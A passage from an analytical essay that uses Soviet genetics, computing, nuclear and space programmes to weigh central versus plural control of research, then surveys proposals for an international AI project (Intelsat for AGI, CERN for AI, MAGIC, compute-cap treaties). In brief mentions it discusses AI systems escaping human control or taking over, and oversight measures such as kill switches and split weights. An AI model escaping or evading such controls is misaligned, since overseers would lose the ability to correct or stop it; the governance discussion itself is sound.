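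The ICL alternative is easier to defend, because ICL was willing to help. Its supporters would need to show that ICL's engineers would have delivered a working operating system to customers before 1973, and that their help could have survived the Western embargo and the end of détente, which stopped the talks with IBM.

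## The view that central control was the cause

The Soviet leadership made both decisions, and one explanation attributes what went wrong almost entirely to this central control. A central authority has to judge work that it understands less well than the people doing it, and if it judges badly, nobody else has the means to prove it wrong. On this view, Stalin's prejudices and poor Soviet chips made matters worse, but any country that ran its research this way would eventually make the same kind of mistake.

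### Polanyi and Bernal

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at Manchester, developed this argument with Soviet science in mind. Márta Fehér notes that as early as 1942, six years before the ban, he used the Lysenko affair to show how state direction could corrupt a science.

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a team must finish quickly. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few of them will fit together. The team does well only if everyone works on the same puzzle in sight of the others, because whenever one helper fits a piece, the others can see what to try next. A supervisor who told every helper what to do would slow the team to the pace of one person. Scientists coordinate similarly, by reading one another's results and choosing their next problem accordingly.

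Polanyi thought that no central office could take over this job, because nobody understands enough of science. Each scientist can judge only a small field and parts of the neighbouring ones, so it takes a chain of overlapping judgements to cover the whole. The uses of research are also unpredictable. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, a BBC panel asked Polanyi and Bertrand Russell what technical use relativity might have, and neither could think of one.

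Polanyi concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His example of killing it was Soviet genetics, which he said had stopped for 25 years. That figure is too high, since the ban began only in 1948.

Polanyi's main evidence against milder forms of planning came from Britain. In 1945 the physicist Sir Charles Darwin asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. A year later its committees had produced some vague reports and seven recommendations for new research schools, which the universities largely ignored. He treated this as proof that a centre cannot improve on scientists' own choices. But the committees had no money to give out and no power over appointments, so their failure is weak evidence about a centre that has both.

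Polanyi objected to authorities overruling scientists, as the Party did in 1948. He thought it made no difference whether grants came from one funder or many, provided the funders followed scientific opinion.

J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist, made the best-known opposing case. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) argued that hunger, war and much disease continued only because political and economic systems were out of date. He thought a serious, well-funded scientific effort could deal with many of the remaining evils, but only if society consciously directed science towards its needs. He did not want scientists to work under orders. He thought they already cooperated by giving and taking advice, and he hoped the rest of society would learn to do the same.

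This is a reasonable reply to Polanyi, because scientists who choose their own problems may neglect the ones that matter most to other people. Polanyi conceded that in an emergency scientists would willingly work on public tasks.

Bernal's judgement of actual Soviet planning was much worse. In October 1949, fourteen months after the August session, he told a London audience about a recent visit to Moscow. The lecture, *Science in the USSR To-day*, quotes Lysenko as assuring him, "The tasks are planned. The thoughts are free." Bernal believed him. He also met Sergei Vavilov, whose diary recorded his shame at the ban, and came away thinking that Soviet scientists knew exactly what they were doing. He summed up their position as "You can do what you like, but you get hell if you do wrong." He meant this as praise, though he admitted that it paralysed cautious people. The threat of punishment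 would also discourage people from reporting failures, which planners need to know about to correct the plan.

### One judge or several

Polanyi's argument depends on how little a centre knows. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, focus instead on how the people who judge projects are arranged, and assume that all of them make mistakes. In a "polyarchy" any one judge can approve a project, so an inventor whom one patron turns away can try another. In a "hierarchy" a project needs approval at every level.

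Suppose a judge approves a good idea with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If there are two independent judges and either can support an idea alone, a good idea gets support with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. If both judges must agree, the probabilities fall to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for a good idea and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for a bad one.

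A second patron therefore rescues some good ideas and lets in more bad ones. Whether that is worth it depends on what a bad idea costs. Let half of all ideas be good, let a good one be worth 1 if someone approves it, and let a bad one cost *c*. The average idea is then worth:

- 0.5 × (0.91 − 0.36*c*) with two patrons
- 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.20*c*) with a single judge
- 0.5 × (0.49 − 0.04*c*) with a double veto

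Two patrons do better than a single judge if 0.21 is more than 0.16*c*, so *c* must be below about 1.31. They do better than a double veto if 0.42 is more than 0.32*c*, which gives the same limit.

| Cost of a bad approved idea | Two patrons | Single judge | Double veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.365 | 0.300 | 0.235 |
| 1.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | −0.085 | 0.050 | 0.185 |

A single judge is never the best of the three arrangements. Several funders who can each back a project are better when failures do little harm, and several reviewers who can each block one are better when failures do serious harm. This matters for AI if a mistake could be catastrophic.

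The limit also depends on how common good ideas are. If only one idea in ten is good, two patrons are best only if the loss from a bad idea is less than about 0.15, or roughly a seventh of the gain from a good one. Much basic research probably meets that condition, since a failed experiment may lose a few months' work, but the loss from a failed national computer series is far larger.

These figures hold only if the judges make their mistakes independently. Patrons who trained together or fear the same minister will tend to make the same mistakes. If two patrons always agree, they approve 70 percent of good ideas and 20 percent of bad ones, as one judge would, and a double veto gives the same result. If they share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, they approve 80.5 percent of good ideas and 28 percent of bad ones. The limit of 1.31 does not change, but the second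 patron makes only half as much difference.

Independent science has this problem too. The overlapping judgements Polanyi described produce uniform standards, and he conceded that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work. He said, for example, that scientists would strongly discourage a proposal to test the inheritance of acquired characters again. Their shared opinion would probably have stopped Lysenko early, but it might also have stopped a sound idea that looked equally strange.

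A central funder can also make better use of its judges. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that either a hierarchy or a polyarchy is usually somewhat inefficient. With the same probabilities as before, three independent judges deciding by majority would approve 78 percent of good ideas and only 10 percent of bad ones, both better than a single judge's rates. They would also do better than either two patrons or a double veto if the loss from a bad idea were between about 0.5 and 4.6. The model therefore supports independent judgement more than separate budgets, although the funder has to be willing to accept the vote.

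### Projects that nobody stops

Sah and Stiglitz's model deals with the decision to start a project. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, ask what happens when a project turns out badly. A "soft budget constraint", a term from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, exists when an organisation can expect its funder to cover its losses. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, set out the model in stages, to which some simple numbers can be added:

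1. At first nobody knows whether a project will be cheap or expensive to finish. The funder can ask experts and committees for an opinion, but this costs money and time.
2. The research stage costs 1. During it the innovator learns which kind of project it is, but the funder does not.
3. Development costs 3. A cheap project is then complete and brings in 6 on average, for a profit of 2.
4. An expensive project needs another 4. It will have cost 8 in all and will bring in 6, for a loss of 2.

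By the last stage, however, the first 4 has already been spent. Spending another 4 to get 6 now looks worthwhile, so a single funder pays. The innovator expects this and gains personally from finishing a project, so does not stop when the research turns out badly.

Several investors can more credibly refuse to refinance a project. A new investor asked for the final 4 cannot see how carefully the first investor supervised the work, and the first investor has less reason to supervise carefully because it will have to share the proceeds. Refinancing may then be a bad deal for everyone. If it is, the innovator expects no rescue and gives up after the research stage, having lost only 1.

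If six projects in ten are expensive, the average project gains 0.2 with several investors (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1) and loses 0.4 with a single funder (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2). The single funder should therefore refuse such projects unless it can identify the cheap ones beforehand, so it relies on committees and reviews, which reject some promising projects and delay others. It also runs fewer projects in parallel. In an earlier version of the paper, *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, Qian and Xu (1992) add that a market may waste money on duplicate projects and still come out ahead, because it drops the bad ones.

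Advance screening works well when experts already understand the field, so the model predicts that central systems will do better in such fields. Qian and Xu use this to explain why central systems did well in nuclear and aerospace work but badly in computing. In *Two Innovation Economies*, Janeway similarly argues that government-backed "national champions" can help a market economy catch up in technology that others have already developed, but that they blocked progress in Britain, France and Germany in the early years of computing. If Janeway is right, a government can cause this kind of damage without Soviet institutions.

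Broader evidence gives this view some support. *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2020) cites Kornai's list of 87 revolutionary innovations from the Soviet era, 86 of which came from capitalist economies. But those economies were together larger and richer, and they traded with one another, so the list cannot isolate the effect of central funding. Guo and colleagues also compared drug companies, which avoids that problem, and found that those with more outside research partners produced more new kinds of drug. This fits the theory, though successful companies may attract more partners.

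Some economists reject the model's premise. Popov, in *A Myth of Soft Budget Constraints in Socialist Economies*, argues that soft budget constraints were rare under socialism and became common in Russia and much of Eastern Europe only in the 1990s. He may be right about state finances in general, but the premise seems more likely to hold for research, because Soviet institutes rarely closed.

The account of aerospace is more doubtful. Harrison's *The Market for Inventions* examines the Soviet search for new aircraft engines in the 1930s and 1940s. Officials did not know how the technology would develop or where to look for breakthroughs, and they understood less than the designers they were paying, yet the process worked. If officials knew so little, advance screening along a known path cannot fully explain Soviet success in aviation.

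### How well the models fit the computing decision

Qian and Xu's model describes the 1967 choice well. The commission preferred a working foreign design to domestic ones whose prospects were uncertain. In 1969 the opponents of a switch to ICL relied heavily on the argument that much work was already finished. A funder in the model reasons the same way at the last stage, when it counts only the remaining costs.

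The years before and after fit this view less well. A central system would be expected to run few projects in parallel, but before 1967 the Soviet Union had too many rival computer designs. The state was also able to stop projects. It ended the Ural and Minsk lines, both of which worked, and later cancelled much of Ryad-3.

A bigger difficulty is that Soviet machines stayed years behind IBM's even after the Soviet Union decided to copy System/360. By the model's logic, the country should have done well, because it was following a path IBM had already marked out. Late, unreliable chips and poor disk drives explain the lag better than bad screening does. The model therefore explains why officials chose to copy better than it explains why the copies disappointed.

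In Sah and Stiglitz's model, it matters who judges a project. Dorodnitsyn's commission judged this one at three stages, so the three checks were not independent. Polish engineers built the ES-1032 outside the joint plan, which shows how useful a second backer can be.

But in the model, each idea is separate, so approving one takes nothing away from another. Computer architectures are different, because each additional one divides the available programs and programmers. Deciding centrally to have one main architecture could therefore make sense even if deciding centrally which experiments to run would not.

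### Lysenko and the screen

Lysenko is much harder for Qian and Xu to explain. The cautious authority they describe should have rejected him, since his claims were new and untested while the geneticists had established results. The screening worked at first, since specialists advised proper tests of vernalization, but the government did not wait for the tests.

One reason is that the model leaves out false promises. At the screening stage, its innovators know no more than the funder, so they have nothing to hide or exaggerate. Lysenko, by contrast, promised new varieties even sooner than the government demanded. An authority that wants fast results and does not check promises will favour whoever promises most.

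Bernal's lecture shows how persuasive this could be, even to a good scientist under no pressure. He admired Lysenko for getting results quickly, and said that breeding a better millet would have taken four or five years that the country could not spare. But by his own account, much of the gain in millet came from sowing later and further apart, which has nothing to do with heredity. He also repeated a claim from a popular booklet that yields had risen from two to eighty per hectare, though he was not sure whether the unit was pounds.

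The model's account of failing projects does not fit either. In the model, the funder continues a failing project because the remaining work will bring in more than it costs. The poor harvest of branching wheat in 1947 gave Stalin no such reason, and he continued because he believed in the theory.

Sah and Stiglitz's model comes closer to explaining what happened. Until 1948 Soviet geneticists had two possible patrons, since the Academy of Sciences could support those whom VASKhNIL rejected. The August session left both academies in place but made their judgements, in the model's terms, perfectly correlated, so a good idea rejected by one no longer had a second chance with the other.

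A companion paper, *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), helps explain why the effects lasted. It finds that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A capable leader improves appointments throughout the system, and an incapable one can presumably do as much harm. Lysenko's supporters were still running VASKhNIL long after he fell. Stalin used the same concentrated power to rescue linguistics in 1950, when he happened to back the better side. Central control may therefore make very good and very bad outcomes more likely without making the average decision worse.

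None of this explains the ban on genetics. The judges in these models sometimes reject good ideas, but they have no reason to dismiss the people who hold them or to destroy their fruit flies. An authority that had only misjudged Lysenko could have given him most of the money and left the geneticists a few laboratories, which was all his opponents at the August session asked for. Those laboratories would have cost little and protected the country if Lysenko turned out to be wrong.

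## The view that Soviet conditions were the cause

People who blame conditions peculiar to the Soviet Union point out that Western governments also pay for much of their countries' basic research, and that none of them has outlawed genetics. They blame police terror, an official philosophy with authority over science, isolation from colleagues abroad, and the lack of a free press or independent courts. A lecturer whom the ministry dismissed in 1948 could not sue, and no newspaper was free to investigate Lysenko's harvests.

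Roll-Hansen (1988), in *Der Aufstieg des Lyssenkoismus*, credits David Joravsky with the classic account of how Stalinist terror and "bossism" stifled real science. A Times Higher Education review of Roll-Hansen's later book suggests that planning science turns into policing scientific thought only under rather special conditions.

### Pressure for practical results

Roll-Hansen only partly supports this view. He thinks the harm done by direct suppression is too obvious to teach us much, and asks instead how Lysenko became respectable. Roll-Hansen points out in *A lesson from Lysenkoism?* (2010) that Vavilov gave Lysenko's methods a prominent place in a 1935 treatise on plant breeding and was still defending him in scientific debates that summer. He adds in *Epilogue to Lysenko debate* (2010) that genuine scientists still widely supported Lysenko at a genetics conference in December 1936.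 Lysenko had made his name in plant physiology, and foreign scientists respected his work on vernalization until well after the Second World War.

Roll-Hansen traces this support to the "practice criterion" of truth. Scientists had accepted it themselves, so they could not easily object when Lysenko reported quick practical results. Soviet science was also growing too fast to maintain its usual standards of qualification. By the mid-1930s Lysenko held high posts, and an official with no training in biology had little reason to trust his critics over him.

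The timing supports Roll-Hansen's view, because much of this cooperation came before the worst of the Great Purge. But scientists already had reasons to be afraid. *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov, 1996) describes how senior scientists faced charges of sabotage between 1928 and 1932. The police arrested Petr Lazarev, a leading physicist, in 1931, and the authorities closed his institute.

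Roll-Hansen thinks demands for practical results helped Lysenko to rise, but such demands are common outside the Soviet Union too. He argues that they can distort science under normal conditions, and he worries about their effect on Western research since the 1960s. He does think the suppression of public criticism made Soviet mistakes unusually hard to correct, which helped to keep Lysenko in power.

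### Competing for one patron

Krementsov argues in *Stalinist Science* that officials and scientists ran the system together, so he also rejects the simple picture of officials oppressing scientists. A leading geneticist worked in the Central Committee's science department. According to the summary in Spinuzzi (2017), *Reading :: Stalinist Science*, scientists in the 1920s could seek help from patrons in several government and Party agencies. Almost every agency changed leadership in 1929–30, which broke many of these ties. During the purge, the police arrested scientists for their links to patrons who had become "enemies of the people". Genetics lost its main supporters in government. By the late 1930s, the Central Committee was the only patron left.

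Rival scientists now had to compete for the same patron's favour, and they learned to present their quarrels in political language. Geneticists did this too, using foreign praise for Soviet genetics after the war to undermine Lysenko, but the tactic worked only while the wartime alliance lasted. Foreign approval had become dangerous by 1947, when the Central Committee ordered a "court of honour" in the health ministry after two medical researchers tried to publish a book in the United States.

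After the August session, scientists in medicine, psychology and other fields protected their work by declaring that it had always been Michurinist. One geneticist whose department had closed wrote to Stalin about the military importance of genetic research on microbes, and the letter worked. Krementsov concludes that the Michurinist revision outside agriculture was mainly rhetorical. That may be true of psychology, but it understates the effect on university biology, where whole departments lost their staff.

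### Why physics escaped

Physicists lived under the same police and official philosophy. Critics had long attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealistic" and out of touch with practice. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) describes this conflict as lasting almost three decades. After August 1948, physicists at Moscow University saw a chance to use such charges against the Academy of Sciences, whose members controlled journals and resources.

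That November the minister of higher education and Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president, drafted a request for a national conference. Vavilov added a line ensuring that the Academy would take part, because Lysenko had won partly by arranging his session before the Academy could react. The organising committee then held 41 long meetings to prepare the speeches. In its draft resolution, it accused Lev Landau and Abram Joffe of grovelling to the West and criticised Yakov Frenkel for spreading idealism. The committee expected 600 participants on 21 March 1949, but the conference never took place.

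Borinskaya and colleagues give the usual explanation, that nuclear research was too valuable to the military. In a popular version of the story, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the nuclear project, warned Beria that the conference would delay the bomb. According to *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), The American Spectator's review of David Holloway's history, Stalin cancelled the conference and told Beria to leave the physicists in peace.

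Kojevnikov found no document to support this. The Central Committee's Secretariat postponed the conference on 9 April, after its propaganda chief called the preparations inadequate and suggested no new date. There is no evidence that Stalin or Beria took part, and Kurchatov had not yet shown that he could build a bomb. Kojevnikov suspects that a quiet bureaucratic intrigue led to the postponement. He also thinks the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning any theory, because the dispute was mainly between institutions.

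There is better evidence that nuclear work protected individual physicists. The committee's critics spared everyone in the bomb project. The Party investigated Lev Altshuler, a physicist at the weapons laboratory, for openly defending genetics. Yuli Khariton, the laboratory's scientific head, told Beria that he needed Altshuler, and Beria left him alone.

Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who worked on the British and American atomic bombs, instead believes physics survived because it had courageous leaders and no ambitious charlatan like Lysenko, as he writes in The New York Review of Books. This fits Kojevnikov's account, since the university physicists had no rival theory to make compulsory. Under either explanation, the official philosophy alone did not determine which sciences the Party banned.

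### The bomb

The Soviet nuclear project is a good test of the claim that terror ruins science, because Beria, who had run the secret police, was in charge of it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says Stalin made the project the state's highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium. Beria had a representative in every nuclear plant to watch the scientists.

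Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the decision to copy it to Beria. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Both accounts could be true if the pressure came from Beria. The first target date was 1947, but problems with plutonium production delayed the test until August 1949.

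Soviet physicists kept working on their own ideas, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful fission bomb of their own design. Their work on the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, shows more clearly why a second team was useful. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American design, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the problem. Yakov Zeldovich's group saw the intelligence, but Igor Tamm's group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov, did not.

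The design Fuchs had described was unworkable. Sakharov proposed a different one, with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium, and a test of it in August 1953 released as much energy as about 400,000 tonnes of TNT. If everyone had followed the intelligence, the Soviet Union would probably have waited longer for a hydrogen bomb.

The project's managers also had a test that nobody could fake. Even so, Beria distrusted his scientists. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor, Beria asked how he could be sure it was working. Immediately after the 1949 explosion, he asked a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 whether this one had looked the same. Soviet scientists later told a story that he had drawn up a list of punishments in case the bomb failed. Holloway doubts the list existed, but thinks the story shows how much the scientists feared failure.

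Beria had to answer for failure too, so he had good reason to find out about problems early. He wrote to Stalin when the project could not meet its first deadlines. In genetics the patron was Stalin himself, and nobody could hold him responsible when the branching wheat failed.

The bomb project had other advantages that genetics lacked. It began with a strong group of pre-war physicists and had almost unlimited money. Its leaders could also check their work against foreign research, because spies gave them the contact with Western science that other Soviet scientists had lost.

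### Rockets and the Moon

The state paid for the whole space programme but divided the work among rival design bureaus. Sergei Korolev, Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel ran competing rocket bureaus, while Valentin Glushko led the main bureau for large engines. The police had arrested Korolev in 1938, during the terror, and he had spent years in a labour camp and in prison design offices. His bureau launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first person into orbit in 1961. Foreigners could track a satellite, so a chief designer could not falsely claim a success in orbit.

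The rivalry hurt the Soviet effort to reach the Moon. In 1964, three years after President Kennedy had set the American goal, the Soviet government assigned the landing to Korolev and a flight around the Moon to Chelomei. The two bureaus began building separate rockets and spacecraft. Korolev and Glushko also quarrelled over fuel, and Glushko refused to make engines for Korolev's giant N1 rocket, so Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft-engine designer with little experience of rockets. The N1 needed 30 engines in its first stage, and all four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed.

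Rivalry was only one cause of the programme's problems. The Soviet Union also started late and spent less than the United States, and Korolev died in 1966. But the programme did suffer because nobody made the chief designers settle on one plan in time. NASA chose its landing method in 1962, and its contractors then built to a common plan. Competing teams are most useful before anyone knows which design will work. Once a project needs a rocket the size of the N1, running two programmes can leave both short of money and people. Chelomei's Proton rocket later launched satellites and space stations for decades, though, so his work was not all wasted.

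Przhiyalkovsky reports that engineers in Moscow also met their deadline in 1968 for the lunar programme's Argon-11S, a computer that guided unmanned Zond spacecraft around the Moon. It had three copies of its hardware in case one failed. Soviet computer engineers could therefore meet a demanding deadline, though a few spacecraft computers are much easier to supply than thousands of mainframes with software and disk drives. After the Argon engineers' institute became part of the Unified System's centre, the best staff, space and money went to the IBM-compatible machines.

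### Separating the two explanations

The bomb and the space programme show that central funding can produce excellent work when results are easy to check, someone powerful will suffer if the project fails, and more than one team can try. Beria's bomb project also operated under fear and secrecy, so its success is evidence against blaming either terror alone or central funding alone.

People who blame centralisation can reply that a single authority allows terror or ideology to affect an entire field. The arrests of the 1930s did not end genetics, and the Party could ban it in 1948 only because it controlled every institution that employed geneticists.

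Krementsov's history makes the two causes harder to separate. Terror helped create the single authority by removing the other patrons, and that authority later made the ban possible. No Soviet episode shows what terror would have done to a science with many independent funders.

The years after Stalin's death come closest to a test, because mass terror ended while funding stayed central. Geneticists were soon able to work in physics institutes and Novosibirsk, which suggests that fear had been holding research back. But Khrushchev's support preserved much of Lysenko's influence over teaching and farming until 1964, so central authority was enough to prolong part of the ban without mass terror. The test is imperfect because censorship also continued after 1953, and it does not show whether the Party could have imposed the ban in 1948 without terror.

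The decision to copy IBM computers is harder to explain by Soviet conditions. Opponents could put their case to the minister, and official patriotism would have been a reason to choose a Soviet design. Yet the state chose IBM's architecture for most of its civilian mainframes.

The Western embargo could support the view that Soviet conditions were the cause, as could the secrecy of the 1967 decree, which kept computer users from debating it. Factories also had no free choice of supplier, but this is an example of central control, so it does not support a rival explanation.

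The evidence better fits a more limited version of the view, in which central control was enough to commit the country to a disputed computer design, but the attempt to eliminate genetics also depended on fear and on a leader whom nobody could publicly contradict. The engineers who opposed the computer design kept their careers, and Lebedev's institute continued its own work. Two cases cannot prove that this difference is general, especially since Stalin believed in Lysenko's theory and no Soviet leader was similarly attached to IBM's architecture.

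## What an international AI project would centralise

Proposals for an international AI project differ mainly in whether they would give anyone the kind of control over AI research that the Party had over genetics. Some would only pool money and equipment, while others would outlaw developing the most capable models outside the project.

Most of the proposed bans apply to frontier training runs, which train AI models at or near the largest scale yet attempted. During training, specialised chips adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The largest runs need thousands of expensive chips, so governments could detect them much more easily than they could detect work on a new algorithm.

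### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

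The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invite other countries to join, including China. Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, they could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model only if the project approved and inspectors could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would get a share of the profits and access to some of the project's models. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that neither joined nor respected the limit.

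Members' votes would depend on their investment. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent together. The plan reserves another 10 percent for countries in good standing and offers the last 23 percent to later investors, including companies, which could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including which company to hire, when to release a model and whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine.

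If companies bought the whole 23 percent and nobody else received the attached votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. That is just over two-thirds, so only the rule that five other founding members must agree would stop it from making major decisions alone. MacAskill's draft treaty omits that rule.

The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The contractors would presumably choose most of the technical methods. But the plan allows a single contractor, and if that contractor persisted with a failing method, members might need a two-thirds vote to hire another.

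Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the model's encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use the model. MacAskill includes these checks to prevent the United States from seizing control after AGI arrives. The checks would let other members stop the project, but the treaty would still bar those members from starting a rival one.

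MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly so that the developers can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking them. He compares the plan with three alternatives and lists its drawbacks against each:

- Compared with regulated private companies, it could concentrate power, invite abuse of that power and reduce innovation.
- Compared with a project run by the United States alone, it would be more bureaucratic, so it might fall behind competitors or make mistakes that let AI systems take over. With more countries involved, secrets would also be harder to keep.
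- Compared with a project led by the United Nations, it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict.

He still tentatively prefers his plan to all three. His aims, in rough order of importance, start with political feasibility and end with avoiding locking in major decisions where possible.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also describes a way to leave more work outside the project. Governments would restrict only the most dangerous AI abilities, above all AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the two kinds of ability.

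The treaty would be an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But if the project chose a poor approach and never reached AGI, the interim rules could stay in force until 2045. Members could amend them earlier only by a two-thirds vote, which the United States could block.

### What happened to the first Intelsat

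The original Intelsat also began with American control and a promise to renegotiate. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements the United States signed with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. The agreements gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and guaranteed its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent, which the Americans could not reach without some European votes. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system and hired other companies through competition to develop the technology. By 1969 the satellites covered every inhabited continent.

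Intelsat's interim agreements did not allow separate regional systems. The United States wanted to keep that rule, but the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, set up a procedure for creating such systems and capped the American vote at 40 percent. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, then lost much of its telephone business to fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It became a private company in 2001.

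Intelsat is a good precedent for a dominant country giving up control on schedule. But it had no authority over cables, so they could develop outside it and take its customers. MacAskill's project would have authority over any method of building AI that needed a very large training run. Only approaches that used less computing power could develop freely outside it.

### Pooling resources without a monopoly

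Other proposals are named after CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member countries share equipment that none of them would build alone. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (Miles Brundage, 2024) describes a civilian "CERN for AI" that would begin with a few countries and companies and gradually become the leading developer. The partners would work first on secure chips and data centres, then on safety, and then combine their efforts to build much more capable models. They could increase their commitments in small steps. For example, one company could contribute 1 percent of its computing power, a second could match it, and the first could then give 3 percent.

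Brundage has not settled whether competing with the project would be illegal. In his proposal, many teams would work on safety at first, but the partners would later concentrate on one or a few systems because they could not afford to scale up everything. He wants to spread control widely, perhaps by giving some decisions to people chosen at random. He also concedes that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and he asks, but does not answer, how its members could wind it down if it failed.

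The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has a more specific plan for dealing with research that fails. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* (2025) proposes an institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years and whose members would be European countries and a few partners such as Canada. A board of national representatives would set the strategy, but Programme Directors would choose the research methods and award grants. Each director would have to defend a plan before experts during a three-month trial period. Programmes would run in parallel and, unlike Soviet block grants, would end after five to seven years. CFG would consider the institution a success even if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals. The institution would compete with private companies, whose work CFG does not propose to ban.

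Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, would divide the work among separate laboratories. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he proposes that they be non-profit and independent of governments, partly to avoid a single point of failure. In comments to an American advisory committee, he adds that governments would provide most of the money and that the laboratories would share classified research only within the network. Their purpose would be to prepare defences against AI systems that escape human control. One laboratory could make a mistake without committing the others to it, although they might all develop the same blind spots if they shared secrets only with one another.

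### A single legal developer

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would centralise far more. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that it should be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They suggest limiting everyone else's training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Member countries would require cloud-computing companies to block larger runs and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that did not comply.

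MAGIC would also commit to a technical approach from the start. It would restrict today's method of training large "black-box" models, whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and look for designs that it could prove safe. It would first try to match existing models and would build more capable ones only if that succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little experimental evidence for these safer designs. The world would therefore give up the method that currently works best in favour of ones that might not work at all. That may be worthwhile if the current method is as dangerous as they fear, but nobody outside MAGIC could legally test at full scale whether the choice was right.

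The MAGIC proposal concedes that centralisation could limit innovation and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. It therefore suggests a looser version, with fewer than ten laboratories each setting its own scientific direction, though this would be harder to secure. Former staff would be barred from similar projects, so a scientist who lost an argument inside MAGIC could not leave and continue the work elsewhere. The proposal sets no end date.

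### Stopping first

Some researchers would halt frontier development before creating any joint project. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of such a moratorium, based partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller version. Under it, a council led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit some models had already exceeded by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval.

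The agreement would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one of 10²⁷ in a little over six years, so limiting computing power alone would not be enough. Inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods, and would interview researchers to check that they were not working on banned topics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think the risk of human extinction is high enough to make it necessary here. Specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars, would remain legal.

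The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only when development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The conditions for lifting it might include a long record of making AI systems safe and a single, globally monitored development project.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such a halt could end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in his survey set specific conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He argues that if the halt lasted until a global project was set up, a country whose participation was essential could prolong it by refusing to join. He recommends that governments use the first five years to agree on conditions for relaxing the limits. If they failed, they could extend the halt for two years or end it.

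### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Is outside work banned? | Teams inside | Who chooses the technical approach | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
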